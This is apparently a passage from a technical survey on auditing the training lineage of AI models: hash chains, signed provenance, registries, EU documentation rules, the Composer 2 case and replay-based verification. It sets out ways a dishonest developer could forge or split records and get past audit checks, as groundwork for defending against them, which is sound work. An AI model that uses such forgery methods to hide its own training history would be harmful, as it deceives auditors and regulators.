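*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) combines most of these parts in one scheme. Berghoff, who worked at the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, was concerned with poisoning, in which an attacker slips specially made examples into the training data. Testing the finished network is unlikely to reveal these examples, so he wanted a record that would at least establish which data the developer had used.

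The root of Berghoff's tree is a hash of five others. They cover the layout of the record, the network's architecture, the training procedure (loss function, optimizer, random seeds and other settings), a numbered list with the hash of every training example, and the checkpoints. A checkpoint after *i* steps contributes

H(i ‖ weights ‖ data ‖ other state)

Each name after *i* stands for the top hash of a smaller tree. "Weights" includes any running averages the optimizer keeps, and "data" covers the numbers of the examples used between this checkpoint and the next. A binary tree joins the checkpoints because an auditor will look at only a few and can't say in advance which. Within a checkpoint, Berghoff prefers wider groups because the auditor reads the whole checkpoint at once.

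The developer signs the root. To check a stretch of training, the auditor verifies the signature and the Merkle proofs, confirms that the training examples match their hashes, and reruns the training for that stretch. Berghoff treats training as deterministic once the seeds and settings are fixed, which is optimistic for large models on many GPUs. The list of settings also omits the code version and appears only once for the whole run, so a change of data mix or learning rate halfway through would have to be planned from the start.

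Berghoff's storage estimates date from a time of smaller models. Berghoff considers networks of about 2²⁷ (134 million) weights and an example tree with one weight per leaf and 16 leaves per group. In such a tree, the first level of hashes for the 405-billion-weight model in the previous section would alone take up 810 GB, as much as the weights. Hashing 64 KiB chunks instead avoids this.

Berghoff also describes an attack in which a dishonest developer understates the number of training steps between two checkpoints. Nobody can detect this without repeating that stretch of training, so all of run R could be hidden between S19 and S20. Random checks are a weak defence if only a few stretches are false. Berghoff calculates that if five of 2,500 stretches are false, an auditor who repeats 50 at random misses all five about 90% of the time. He suggests concentrating on stretches where the weights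 moved unusually far, but adds that an attacker could falsify neighbouring checkpoints to spread the movement out.

The root of Berghoff's tree can't be computed until the last checkpoint exists, so it provides no evidence that the developer wrote the earlier entries during training. *SciCheck* reduces this problem by building a separate Merkle tree for each epoch (one pass through the training data) and recording its root on a ledger as soon as the epoch ends.

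### A chain for fine-tuning

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, chain the individual steps of a fine-tuning run. Their method is for LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. After each step the developer computes

hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)

Δₜ is the update to the added matrices, ηₜ is the learning rate, and metaₜ contains the step and epoch numbers, the identity of the learning-rate schedule and a commitment to the batch. The formula hashes only the update, so the developer doesn't have to hash the whole model at every step. A separate chain links the commitments to the optimizer's running averages. A manifest contains other settings and hashes of the code that prepared the data. Before training starts, an outside registry can record the dataset commitment and the hashes of the manifest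 and the initial model.

Akgül and colleagues also define hₜ as a plain hash of the weights at step *t*, which conflicts with the formula. A customer can compute a plain hash from the downloaded model and compare it with a published value, but the formula's result depends on every update along the way, so it can't be computed from the final weights alone. A usable record needs both values, so the six-field entry contains the weights' own content address as well as the previous hash.

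Each step in this scheme's chain has a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the data, that the update followed the declared procedure. Each proof took between 17 and 31 seconds to produce for sequences of 2,048 tokens. The proofs combine into a single file of 4 to 6 MB, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds.

Even a flawless proof covers only the training done after the initial model. If the developer took R50, fine-tuned it briefly on invoices and sold the result, the proof would correctly show a supervised run with permitted data, but it would omit all the agentic training, which happened before the first hash. An auditor must therefore also ask for the lineage of the starting model.

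### Records written after the fact

The developer can recompute a chain as easily as the auditor can, which is the main weakness of any record that only the developer keeps. Suppose M is really R50. In the week before the audit, the developer copies the genuine entries from P1 to S19, writes a new entry for S20 with R50's content address, computes one new hash and signs it. Hashing R50's file takes longer than the other steps combined.

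In Xu and colleagues' scheme, an auditor recomputes the ledger's dataset commitment, recomputes the chain, compares the first and last weights with the expected ones, and looks for inconsistencies between the recorded scores and the entries. The forged record passes the first three checks, and it also passes the fourth if the developer tests R50 and enters its real scores. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks establish integrity but not faithfulness. The auditor would have to repeat the training from S19 to expose this forgery.

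Hash chains began as a defence against false dates. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a service that receives document hashes from many clients and includes part of the previous client's request in each new certificate. Anyone who doubts a date can ask the clients before and after for their certificates and check that they fit. To insert a document into an earlier part of the sequence, the service would have to find a hash collision or prepare a fake chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. The protection comes largely from the other clients, who hold neighbouring certificates and have no reason to lie. A developer's private chain has no other clients, so the developer can replace all of it.

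The developer can also keep two records from the start. One goes to the auditor and ends at S20 with M as its last checkpoint. The other includes run R and goes to an investor who wants to know how the company trained its best model. Both are internally consistent and have valid signatures. The auditor and the investor usually have no reason to compare their copies. If they did, they would find two signed entries for checkpoint 20 of run S with different weights, which is strong evidence of fraud.

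The remedy is an anchor, a copy of the latest hash that someone else holds or dates. *QCIVET* (2026), a scheme for recording quantum-computing pipelines, suggests using a public log, a timestamping service or a blockchain. A newspaper can also serve as an anchor. Photographs in Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) show a 2018 hash in The New York Times from Surety, a company that has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. Once a hash is anchored, nobody can change an earlier entry without breaking the match with it. But the anchor shows only that the record existed by that date, and a false entry written on the day of training gets the same date as a true one. Anchoring early at least forces a cheater to plan ahead. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that someone else carries out, publishes the Merkle roots of the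 initial model and the dataset, along with the number of steps, before training begins.

A timestamp alone does not expose a developer who keeps two versions of a record, because the developer can timestamp both and later show only one. Everyone has to see the same list, but Laurie and colleagues admit that a dishonest log operator can show different clients different contents. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes that independent witnesses check and sign each new log entry. With more than 3,000 witnesses, even 1,000 of them working together could not pass off two versions. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (2026), by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, sets out a general standard for logs of signed statements, which could include lineage entries. Most audits can use something simpler. *Agent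 Flight Recorder* (2026), which compares anchors for the logs of AI agents, finds a public blockchain justified mainly when the parties have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. A developer and its appointed auditor have already agreed, so the developer could send the auditor the latest 32-byte root every day. A regulator or customer who receives roots separately would need to compare them with the auditor's.

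## Model registries, signed statements and how often lineage is recorded

Hash chains for training runs are still mostly research designs. Developers usually have a model registry instead, which is a database of the models a team has trained. An auditor who asks for a lineage record will probably get an export from that registry.

### Registry fields in MLflow, Weights & Biases and Hugging Face

MLflow and Weights & Biases are tools for logging training runs, and each includes a registry. Hugging Face's nearest equivalent to a registry entry is a block of metadata at the top of each model's page (its model card).

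| Field | MLflow | Weights & Biases | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source run | The software stores the run's ID when a script registers the model | The software links the model to the run that logged it | No standard field |
| Parent model | No standard field, but a person or script can add a tag | The software adds a link if the script declares the parent as an input | `base_model`, which the uploader types or a training library fills in |
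| Dataset version | The script has to log the dataset, and the software then computes a digest | Same as for the parent | `datasets`, a list of names |
| Code version | The software stores the Git commit if the script runs inside a Git project | Same | No standard field |
| Stage | A person or a deployment script sets it | Same | No standard field |

"Stage" here means a model's place in deployment, such as testing or production. None of the three has a standard field for the kind of training, so a reader has to use the run's name, settings or code, all of which the developer chose, to tell whether it was supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. MLflow's "parent run" only groups related jobs, such as the trials in a search for good settings, and doesn't show which weights came from which.

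Weights & Biases draws a lineage graph automatically, but only from what the training script declares. If the script for run S opens P1000 directly from a disk without declaring it as an input, whether through carelessness or dishonesty, the graph will begin at S1, as if S had started from scratch.

Hugging Face's `base_model` field contains the name of the parent repository but no hash or version, so the parent's owner can later replace the files and the entry will still look correct. A second, optional field gives the relation (fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantisation). Some training libraries fill in the parent's name automatically, but generally only if the script loaded the parent from Hugging Face by name.

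Fields that software fills in are less prone to mistakes but not much harder to fake, because the developer normally runs the database and can edit it. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) note in *Atlas* that trackers such as Weights & Biases typically provide only unauthenticated metadata, which is a poor basis for trusting someone else's pipeline.

### Signing a model

A signature at least shows who vouches for an entry. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing software hashes every file in a release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads). It lists the hashes in a manifest, which it then signs. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's own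 files don't change. A recipient hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. This would detect a replaced tokenizer, which a signature on the weights alone would not.

The format lets a developer sign with a bare key, a self-signed certificate, a company certificate or Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account. An auditor can rely on a bare key only if they already know whose it is.

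The manifest doesn't yet have a place for lineage. It has an optional section for extra fields, and Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as training data sources and the hardware used, but their examples don't include parent models.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash, a provenance claim ties it to a process and its inputs, and a property claim ties it to something like a test score. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A". The recipient decides whether to trust A, and trusts A less in future if a claim turns out to be false. This works well enough between companies that deal with each other often. It is less useful to an auditor reviewing a single model, although a false signed claim is at least evidence against the signer.

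CoSAI also recommends signing the model twice, once when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change it in between. In the example, the training system would sign S20 and the release team would sign M. An auditor with both signatures could check that M is a converted copy of the S20 that came out of training, provided nobody had mislabelled the checkpoint before the first signature.

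### Statements about how a model was made

A provenance claim needs a fixed format if software is to check it. In-toto supplies the outer layer: a signed statement that names a file, gives its hash and attaches a set of claims of a stated type. SLSA defines one such type, for claims about how a build service produced the file. For M, leaving out the final conversion, the two together might look like this:

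```
subject      M and its hash
claim type   SLSA provenance
process      supervised fine-tuning, run S
settings     hash of the configuration file
inputs       P1000, the dataset and the code, each with its hash
made by      identity of the training platform
signature    over everything above
```

Because the statement contains M's hash, nobody can attach it to R50 instead. The auditor can use P1000's hash, which is in the list of inputs, to find the previous statement.

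How far a signed statement can be trusted depends heavily on who writes it. If the training script has access to the signing key, the script's author can sign any statement, true or false. SLSA's lowest level requires only that provenance exist, while its third level requires a build service that keeps its signing key out of reach of the jobs it runs.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose in-toto statements for language models and a gate that checks them before a model enters training or deployment. Their training claims cover the data, the code, the software environment, a summary of the settings, the hardware and the run, including its start and end times and the hashes of its outputs. The gate admits the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine. It can admit a model with no signed provenance if the model passes the other checks, which is sensible for a company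 that downloads public models but too lenient for an audit of training history. The training claims also omit the starting weights, which is a more serious problem for lineage because a complete set of claims about run S could leave out P1000. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper. It includes a plan to measure the gate's delay but no measurements so far.

Atlas links each model to its parents and relies on hardware to make the record trustworthy. Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs run the training inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can sign a report of what it is running. A program alongside the training job hashes all inputs and outputs, then signs a record of the step with a key generated inside the environment. Each record includes the hash of each verified input's record. The records go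 into a public-style log built as a Merkle tree, and an auditor can trace a model back through them as far as necessary.

Like the fine-tuning proofs, these records can't cover earlier training that a developer did elsewhere, but an auditor who requires an unbroken chain back to a genesis record would notice the gap.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT (a small language model from 2018) and a model that ranks search results. Atlas made training less than 8% longer in every case. They call these results preliminary. The prototype protects the main processor and the transfers to the GPU, but it doesn't fully protect the GPU itself, where nearly all of a large model's training happens. They list support for training spread over many machines as future work.

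*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) relies on a neutral platform instead of special hardware. The system produces an AI bill of materials, a structured list of what went into a model. Users upload a dataset, a starting model and settings, but they cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model in a fixed workflow, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs both an in-toto record and the bill of materials. Users therefore cannot write false entries about the process, but the platform would accept a poisoned dataset in the right format.

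Creating the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, regardless of training time. That added 3% to the shortest job, which took 13 seconds, and less than 0.2% to the longest, which took 231 seconds. These were tiny jobs on one consumer graphics card. Hashing takes longer for larger files, so an 810 GB checkpoint would add more time, though still little compared with weeks of training.

The platform gives developers much less freedom. It handles only classification and regression in TensorFlow, so nobody could use it for run S, let alone run R. Vandendriessche and colleagues have also not yet linked one bill of materials to the next, so the starting model appears as a hash without a history. They describe the system as a proof of concept, and it shows that a platform can generate the record itself instead of asking the developer for one.

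### Missing parents on Hugging Face

Public practice falls far short of these designs. Lan and colleagues examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable parent metadata for only 25.8%. Popular models had it more often, but it was still missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth. Below the 40th percentile for downloads, the share without it was consistently above 88%.

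Models trained from scratch have no parent to list, but they account for very little of the gap. Fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of all models on the site by 2025, according to the same researchers.

Existing entries are not all reliable either, since users often copy metadata from another repository or edit it by hand. A bill of materials compiled later from this metadata will have the same faults. Vandendriessche and colleagues make this criticism of ALOHA, a tool that generates bills of materials from Hugging Face metadata rather than from monitoring training. Comparing weights can sometimes reveal a missing parent, but a required field for the parent model would take far less work.

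These figures come from a public site where metadata is optional and many uploads are hobby projects. Companies that train large models have reasons to keep better internal records, but nobody has published a comparable census of those records.

### Undeclared dependencies in 714 pipelines

Even a team that keeps careful records can leave things out. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often this happens with Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that tracks the data and models in a machine-learning project. For each stage of a DVC pipeline, such as preparing data, training or evaluation, the team lists the command, the files it depends on and its outputs. When the project changes, DVC reruns a stage only if something on that list has changed, and otherwise keeps the old result.

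Mukhopadhyay and Nalla collected 714 public pipelines and replayed 38,083 saved changes. For each change, they compared the stages DVC would rerun with the stages that a code analysis found to depend on the change. Of 3,969 stages that ran a Python program, 54% used at least one local code file that the team had not declared as a dependency, and 6% did not declare the program itself.

Most gaps did no harm, because the undeclared file rarely changed on its own. But 3.3% of the changes left at least one out-of-date result in place, and 31% of the pipelines had at least one such change. The researchers checked 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36. In 14 of them, the change had plausibly altered the result.

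In January 2024, someone corrected a line in the evaluation script used by the office that values homes for taxation in Cook County, Illinois. The line had capped certain values at 1 instead of keeping them from falling below 1. The script wasn't on the stage's list of dependencies, so DVC would have kept the old evaluation. The office added its scripts to the lists that August. The replay found out-of-date results in 83 of the 264 changes before then and in none of the 141 after.

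A lineage record can link a checkpoint to the wrong code if it leaves out the hash of a file used in training. Suppose the record for run S contains the hash of the training script but not of the imported file that defines the loss. Someone could change that file to train the model to earn a reward instead of imitating worked examples, and the recorded code hash would stay the same.

Signatures don't help with this problem. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also built a release gate that checks who signed each piece of evidence, when, and for which version of each file. It stopped eight of the nine manipulations they tried but missed the ninth, an undeclared dependency. It also released all 1,237 changes in which the replay had found an out-of-date result.

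The remedy requires few extra reruns, at least for code. When the researchers automatically added every local module that a program imports, the share of changes with out-of-date results fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of stages that had to run again rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. A lineage record should therefore get its code hash from a tool that finds the imports or from a snapshot of the entire software environment, not from a hand-typed list.

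Mukhopadhyay and Nalla acknowledge that public DVC projects are not a fair sample of industrial ones. They also tried to rerun 40 of the affected stages, choosing ones that looked easy to run offline. Only three finished with repeatable output. Missing files, missing packages and code errors stopped many of the others, which is discouraging for auditors who hope to repeat a training run from its declared inputs.

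### Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, released the model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) attributes the model's improvement to Cursor's "first continued pretraining run", followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that take hundreds of actions. It doesn't name the model that Cursor started from.

A developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. He routed the editor's network traffic through a program on his own computer and read the name of the model it was requesting:

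```
accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast
```

Anysphere makes Cursor. "Kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning. The rest is guesswork, but "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch, "s515" could be a training step, and "fast" matches the name of the faster version on sale, out of two. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous Composer model, and it soon did so again.

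Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the base model the same day. He said Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) gives the same figure. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead gives it as a quarter of the pretraining, and attributes the discovery to Moonshot's employees. VentureBeat's account of the discovery is more likely to be right, since it includes the method and the full identifier. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base next time.

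Moonshot had no complaint. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said it was proud to provide the foundation and that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

Cursor later published the lineage in some detail. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, named Kimi K2.5 as the starting point, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) sets out the steps:

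```
Kimi K2.5 → continued pretraining, mostly on code
          → further training on longer texts
          → supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks
          → reinforcement learning with tools → Composer 2
```

The real graph has a fork. Cursor added layers that predict several words ahead to make the model faster. It trained these layers from scratch on a checkpoint from the middle of continued pretraining, then joined them to the main model for the two steps before reinforcement learning.

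Cursor had openly announced the agentic training because it was a selling point. Nothing in the launch post was literally false, but the post was incomplete. The omission also mattered for training history, because Moonshot had already given Kimi K2.5 the ability to run up to 100 sub-agents at once. An auditor looking for agentic training would have needed to examine Moonshot's runs as well as Cursor's.

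This kind of discovery is unreliable. Fynn found a label that Cursor could have changed at any time, and it became good evidence only because of the two companies' statements. Hashes would have allowed a better check. Kimi K2.5's weights are public, so Cursor could have given an auditor the hash of its starting checkpoint to compare with the published files. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor did name the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as the base and said its own share of the compute was 85%.

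### What the EU requires about parent models

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how, and its *Model Documentation Form* includes a "Model dependencies" field. If a provider made its model by modifying or fine-tuning general-purpose models already on the market, it lists their names and versions in this field. Otherwise it writes "N/A". Companies that build the model into their own products receive this information automatically, while the authorities can request it.

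Another field, "Model authenticity", is for evidence of where the model came from, such as a secure hash if the provider distributes the files. The hash is optional, and the parent's entry needs only a name. A provider that used other models to generate training data describes them in a separate field, which could reveal distillation. Only the authorities can see these two fields.

The *Transparency Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits companies that sign the code to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after release and to protect it from "unintended alterations". The code does not require them to sign or timestamp the documentation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, including fines, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

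A company that modifies someone else's model often has no such duty. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. Even above the threshold, the company has to document only its own changes and new data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

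By Robinson's figures, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot did, or nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model on the EU market, Cursor would therefore have to list Kimi K2.5 as a dependency. A programmer who only uses the editor would have no right to see that entry. A company that briefly trained an existing model with agentic reinforcement learning, using a tenth of the original compute, would not become a provider.

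The rules are weakest for a developer that trains everything itself. The dependencies field covers only models already on the market, and *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that later training by the original provider never creates a new model. In the example, the developer would correctly write "N/A" whether M came from S20 or R50. Run R belongs in the form's general description of the training process, which has a recommended length of 400 words. The developer must give that description to the authorities if they ask, but not to the customer who bought M.

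## Checking the links by replaying parts of a run

If a developer has written R50's weights into the entry for S20, the hashes won't reveal it, but an auditor can detect it by repeating the recorded training from S19 and checking whether it produces the recorded weights. Repeating all of run P would take as much compute as the original pretraining, so an auditor would normally replay only some segments, which are the stretches of training between neighbouring checkpoints.

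### The procedure

Most published schemes follow the same steps:

1. The developer commits to the record by handing over or publishing a hash that covers all the checkpoints.
2. The auditor draws the segments to replay, using random numbers that did not exist when the developer made the commitment.
3. For each of these segments, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint, the data, the settings and the code. The auditor checks them against the hashes.
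4. The auditor restores the checkpoint and runs the recorded number of steps.
5. The auditor compares the result with the checkpoint recorded at the end of the segment.

The auditor's segments must be drawn after the developer commits to the record, because a developer who knew which segments would be replayed could train those honestly and invent the rest. If the draw were computed only from the record's own hash, the developer could keep changing some trivial detail until no false segment was selected. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) combines the last hash of the chain with the next value from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule, though its prototype uses locally generated numbers instead. An appointed auditor could also pick the segments after receiving the commitment. A beacon is mainly useful for convincing third parties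 that the auditor and developer did not agree on the segments beforehand.

The developer has to keep every full checkpoint until the draw. If each takes about 4 TB, as for the 405-billion-weight model described earlier, run P's 1,000 checkpoints would fill about 4 petabytes. *SciCheck* reduces this by drawing some segments after each epoch, so the trainer can delete the checkpoints not needed to check them. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in its tests. But the total number of draws is fixed, so once all of them have been made, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Deciding separately whether to check each segment, with the same probability every time, would avoid this. A pretraining run that reads most of its text only once would need a draw after every block of, say, 50 checkpoints instead of after every epoch.

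The segments also have to join up. In *OVIG*, the trainer commits to a single ordered list of states, so the end of one segment is the start of the next. The list has to begin with the declared initial model and end with the delivered one. *SciCheck* does not yet require this, so someone could submit segments from one run and release the model from another. Comparing the hashes would prevent this with almost no extra work.

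### Rounding errors and the tolerance

A faithful replay may not reproduce a checkpoint exactly, because GPUs round after each addition and do not always add in the same order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs of different types split long sums among thousands of parallel threads in different ways. The gap between the replay and the record usually grows with each training step.

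The auditor therefore needs a tolerance. *SciCheck* measures the error of a replay as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the weights at the start of the segment, w′ is the recorded weights at the end, ŵ is the weights the replay reached, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. A perfect match gives 0. If the recorded weights never moved during the segment, the error is 1.

To set the tolerance, the auditor replays segments of their own honest run and multiplies the largest error by ten. For an image classifier, one of three types of network tested, this gave tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84. A tolerance of 0.84 is very loose, since it lets the recorded checkpoint be off by 84% of the distance the weights moved. In one test, the trainer had run only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because the replay error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

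The alternative is to remove the variation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a software library that always adds numbers in the same order. When it multiplies two matrices, it computes the entries of the result in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one after another. Different GPUs then produce identical results, but training is slower. On an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, training took 67% longer for a Llama model with a billion weights and 312% longer for the much smaller DistilBERT. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an A100 with more memory took 126% longer. The library supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time.

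Xia and colleagues have since replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using 16-bit numbers, and matched every bit. Exact replay is therefore realistic for fine-tuning models of that size, if the developer used deterministic software from the start. Nobody has yet shown this for a run spread over thousands of GPUs, where the software would also have to combine the machines' results in the same order every time.

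### Proof-of-Learning and training transcripts

Replaying parts of a run began as a way to settle who owned a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) considered a case where someone steals a company's model. The thief gets the final weights but not the intermediate ones, so the company logs checkpoints and the batches used between them as evidence of ownership. A verifier then replays some of the steps, prioritizing those that changed the weights most. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log would take at least as much computation as training, because running training backwards from the final weights takes at least as much as running it forwards.

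Other researchers soon refuted that claim by publishing ways to produce false logs that passed the check and took less computation than training. The argument about running training backwards may still have been correct, but forgers could use other methods.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would log hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the developer would have to account for each hash with a training transcript, consisting of the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. A developer hiding a forbidden run is better equipped to forge a lineage record than the thief in the ownership case, who lacks the true record and wants to avoid the cost of training. The developer has the true record and may be willing to pay twice that cost.

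Shavit suggested several partial defences against this developer but left the problem open. The developer could commit to the settings and data before training, although this is hard for reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist yet. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. The replay could also run on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have vetted and disconnected from any network, so that the verifier never sees the raw data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed building such clusters as an open challenge, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial replay.

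Replaying a tenth of run P would add about 10% to its training compute. Shavit expected developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

### The memorisation test

A cheaper test can cover every segment. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of which data produced a model. Their test relies on the fact that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they compute

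M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so M is high when the model predicts *d* unusually well. If the record is accurate, M for the text in segment 7 should jump at checkpoint 7 and then slowly fade. If the developer listed the data in the wrong order or made up a checkpoint without training, the jump will be at the wrong checkpoint or missing.

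Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and saved every 1,000 steps. It also appeared in published checkpoints of Pythia models and was clearer in the larger ones, up to a billion weights. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Testing 1% of the text, together with their other new checks, would take about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any replays.

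The test can also expose a record that joins checkpoints from two unrelated runs, because the model's memory of the earlier text disappears at the join. This wouldn't help in the example if M is really R50, because R50 descends from S19 and would probably still show traces of the text S19 had learned.

The memorisation test's main weakness is undeclared data, since a verifier cannot test the model on texts that the developer has not disclosed. Replay is better at detecting such data. In the GPT-2 experiments, replaying a segment exposed extra training data equal to 5% of that segment when the data came from a different source. The verifier still has to choose the right segment, and an unusually large change in the weights can help identify it. However, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

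They reported that their tests, combined with a commitment to the random seed, dealt with all the scalable attacks on Proof-of-Learning published by then. The memorisation test is weaker by itself. *OVIG* reports an experiment on a Qwen model in which 86% of attack attempts succeeded when a memorisation score was the only constraint. The paper did not test the full protocol with its replays, so the result mainly shows that the score should not be the only defence.

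### Finding the first step that differs

Arun and colleagues judge that Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data may suit only low-value tasks, although they are promoting a competing method. Their method gives the same training job to two or more trainers. If the final weights differ, a referee with very little computing power works out who is wrong.

Each trainer first sends the referee the hashes of, say, 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that doesn't match. Both trainers then rerun the segment before it and send the hashes of 100 checkpoints within that segment. In a run of a million steps, three rounds are enough to find the step where the trainers diverged. The trainers then send hashes for every operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation with different results, checks that both trainers gave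 it the same inputs, and runs that operation to see who was right.

The extra work for each trainer is small. With 100 checkpoints per round, a trainer reruns

1/100 + 1/100² + 1/100³ + … = 1/99

of the original training, or about 1%. With 20 checkpoints per round, this rises to about 5%. But for a model with 8 billion weights, the checkpoints then take up a few hundred gigabytes instead of a few terabytes.

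If at least one trainer is honest, the referee always accepts the right answer, whereas random sampling catches a forger only with some probability. This requires at least two complete training runs, each slowed down by RepOps. If all the trainers are dishonest, the referee will accept a false result.

Few auditors could afford a second pretraining run, so the method would be more useful for settling disputes. If the auditor replays the segment from S19 to S20 and gets different weights, the developer may blame the auditor's hardware. If both sides use software like RepOps, they can search for the first operation where their results differ and ask a third party to repeat it.

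### OVIG's comparison of gradients

*OVIG* allows for slight differences between results from different GPUs, and compares gradients instead of weights. After a replay, the auditor computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once with the replayed weights and once with the recorded ones, and takes the difference for each weight. The auditor then checks several measures of the spread of these differences, such as the median and the 90th percentile, against limits, because a single total could hide a large deviation in a small part of the model. The limits come from honest replays on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD.

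The tests used Qwen3-4B, BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Most trained only a small part of each model, about 25 million weights in Qwen3-4B. With the limits set from the first 100 steps, the auditor wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. With the limits tripled, honest errors fell well within them, and the auditor still caught every shortcut in the replayed segments, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and using less precise arithmetic than declared.

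The gradient check's advantage over comparing weights was greatest for long segments. The researchers designed an attack that changed the model as much as each check allowed. The attack never succeeded when the auditor compared Qwen's weights after every step, but it always succeeded with segments of 2,000 steps, because rounding differences in honest runs grew over the longer segments and the auditor had to allow a larger tolerance. The gradient check stopped the attack at both lengths.

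Longer segments also need much less storage. Over a million steps of training Qwen's 25 million weights, lengthening the segments from one step to 2,000 reduced the stored evidence from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. With a committee of five auditors and 5% of the segments replayed, verification added 14.3% to the cost of training. The test used a simple optimizer with no running averages to store. A full checkpoint of a 405-billion-weight model is more than 40,000 times the size of one in this test.

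The perfect detection rate applies only to segments that the auditors replay. If a million-step run is divided into 500 segments of 2,000 steps, a 5% sample covers 25 of them. If ten of the 500 were false, the sample would miss them all about 60% of the time. *OVIG* compensates by requiring a deposit, which the trainer loses if a segment fails. For this job, a 5% sample required a deposit of about $493, and a 1% sample about $2,436. The deposit must exceed what the trainer could gain by cheating. That gain is fairly easy to estimate for a trainer who wants to save computing time, but much harder for a developer hiding a forbidden training run.

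### SciCheck's results

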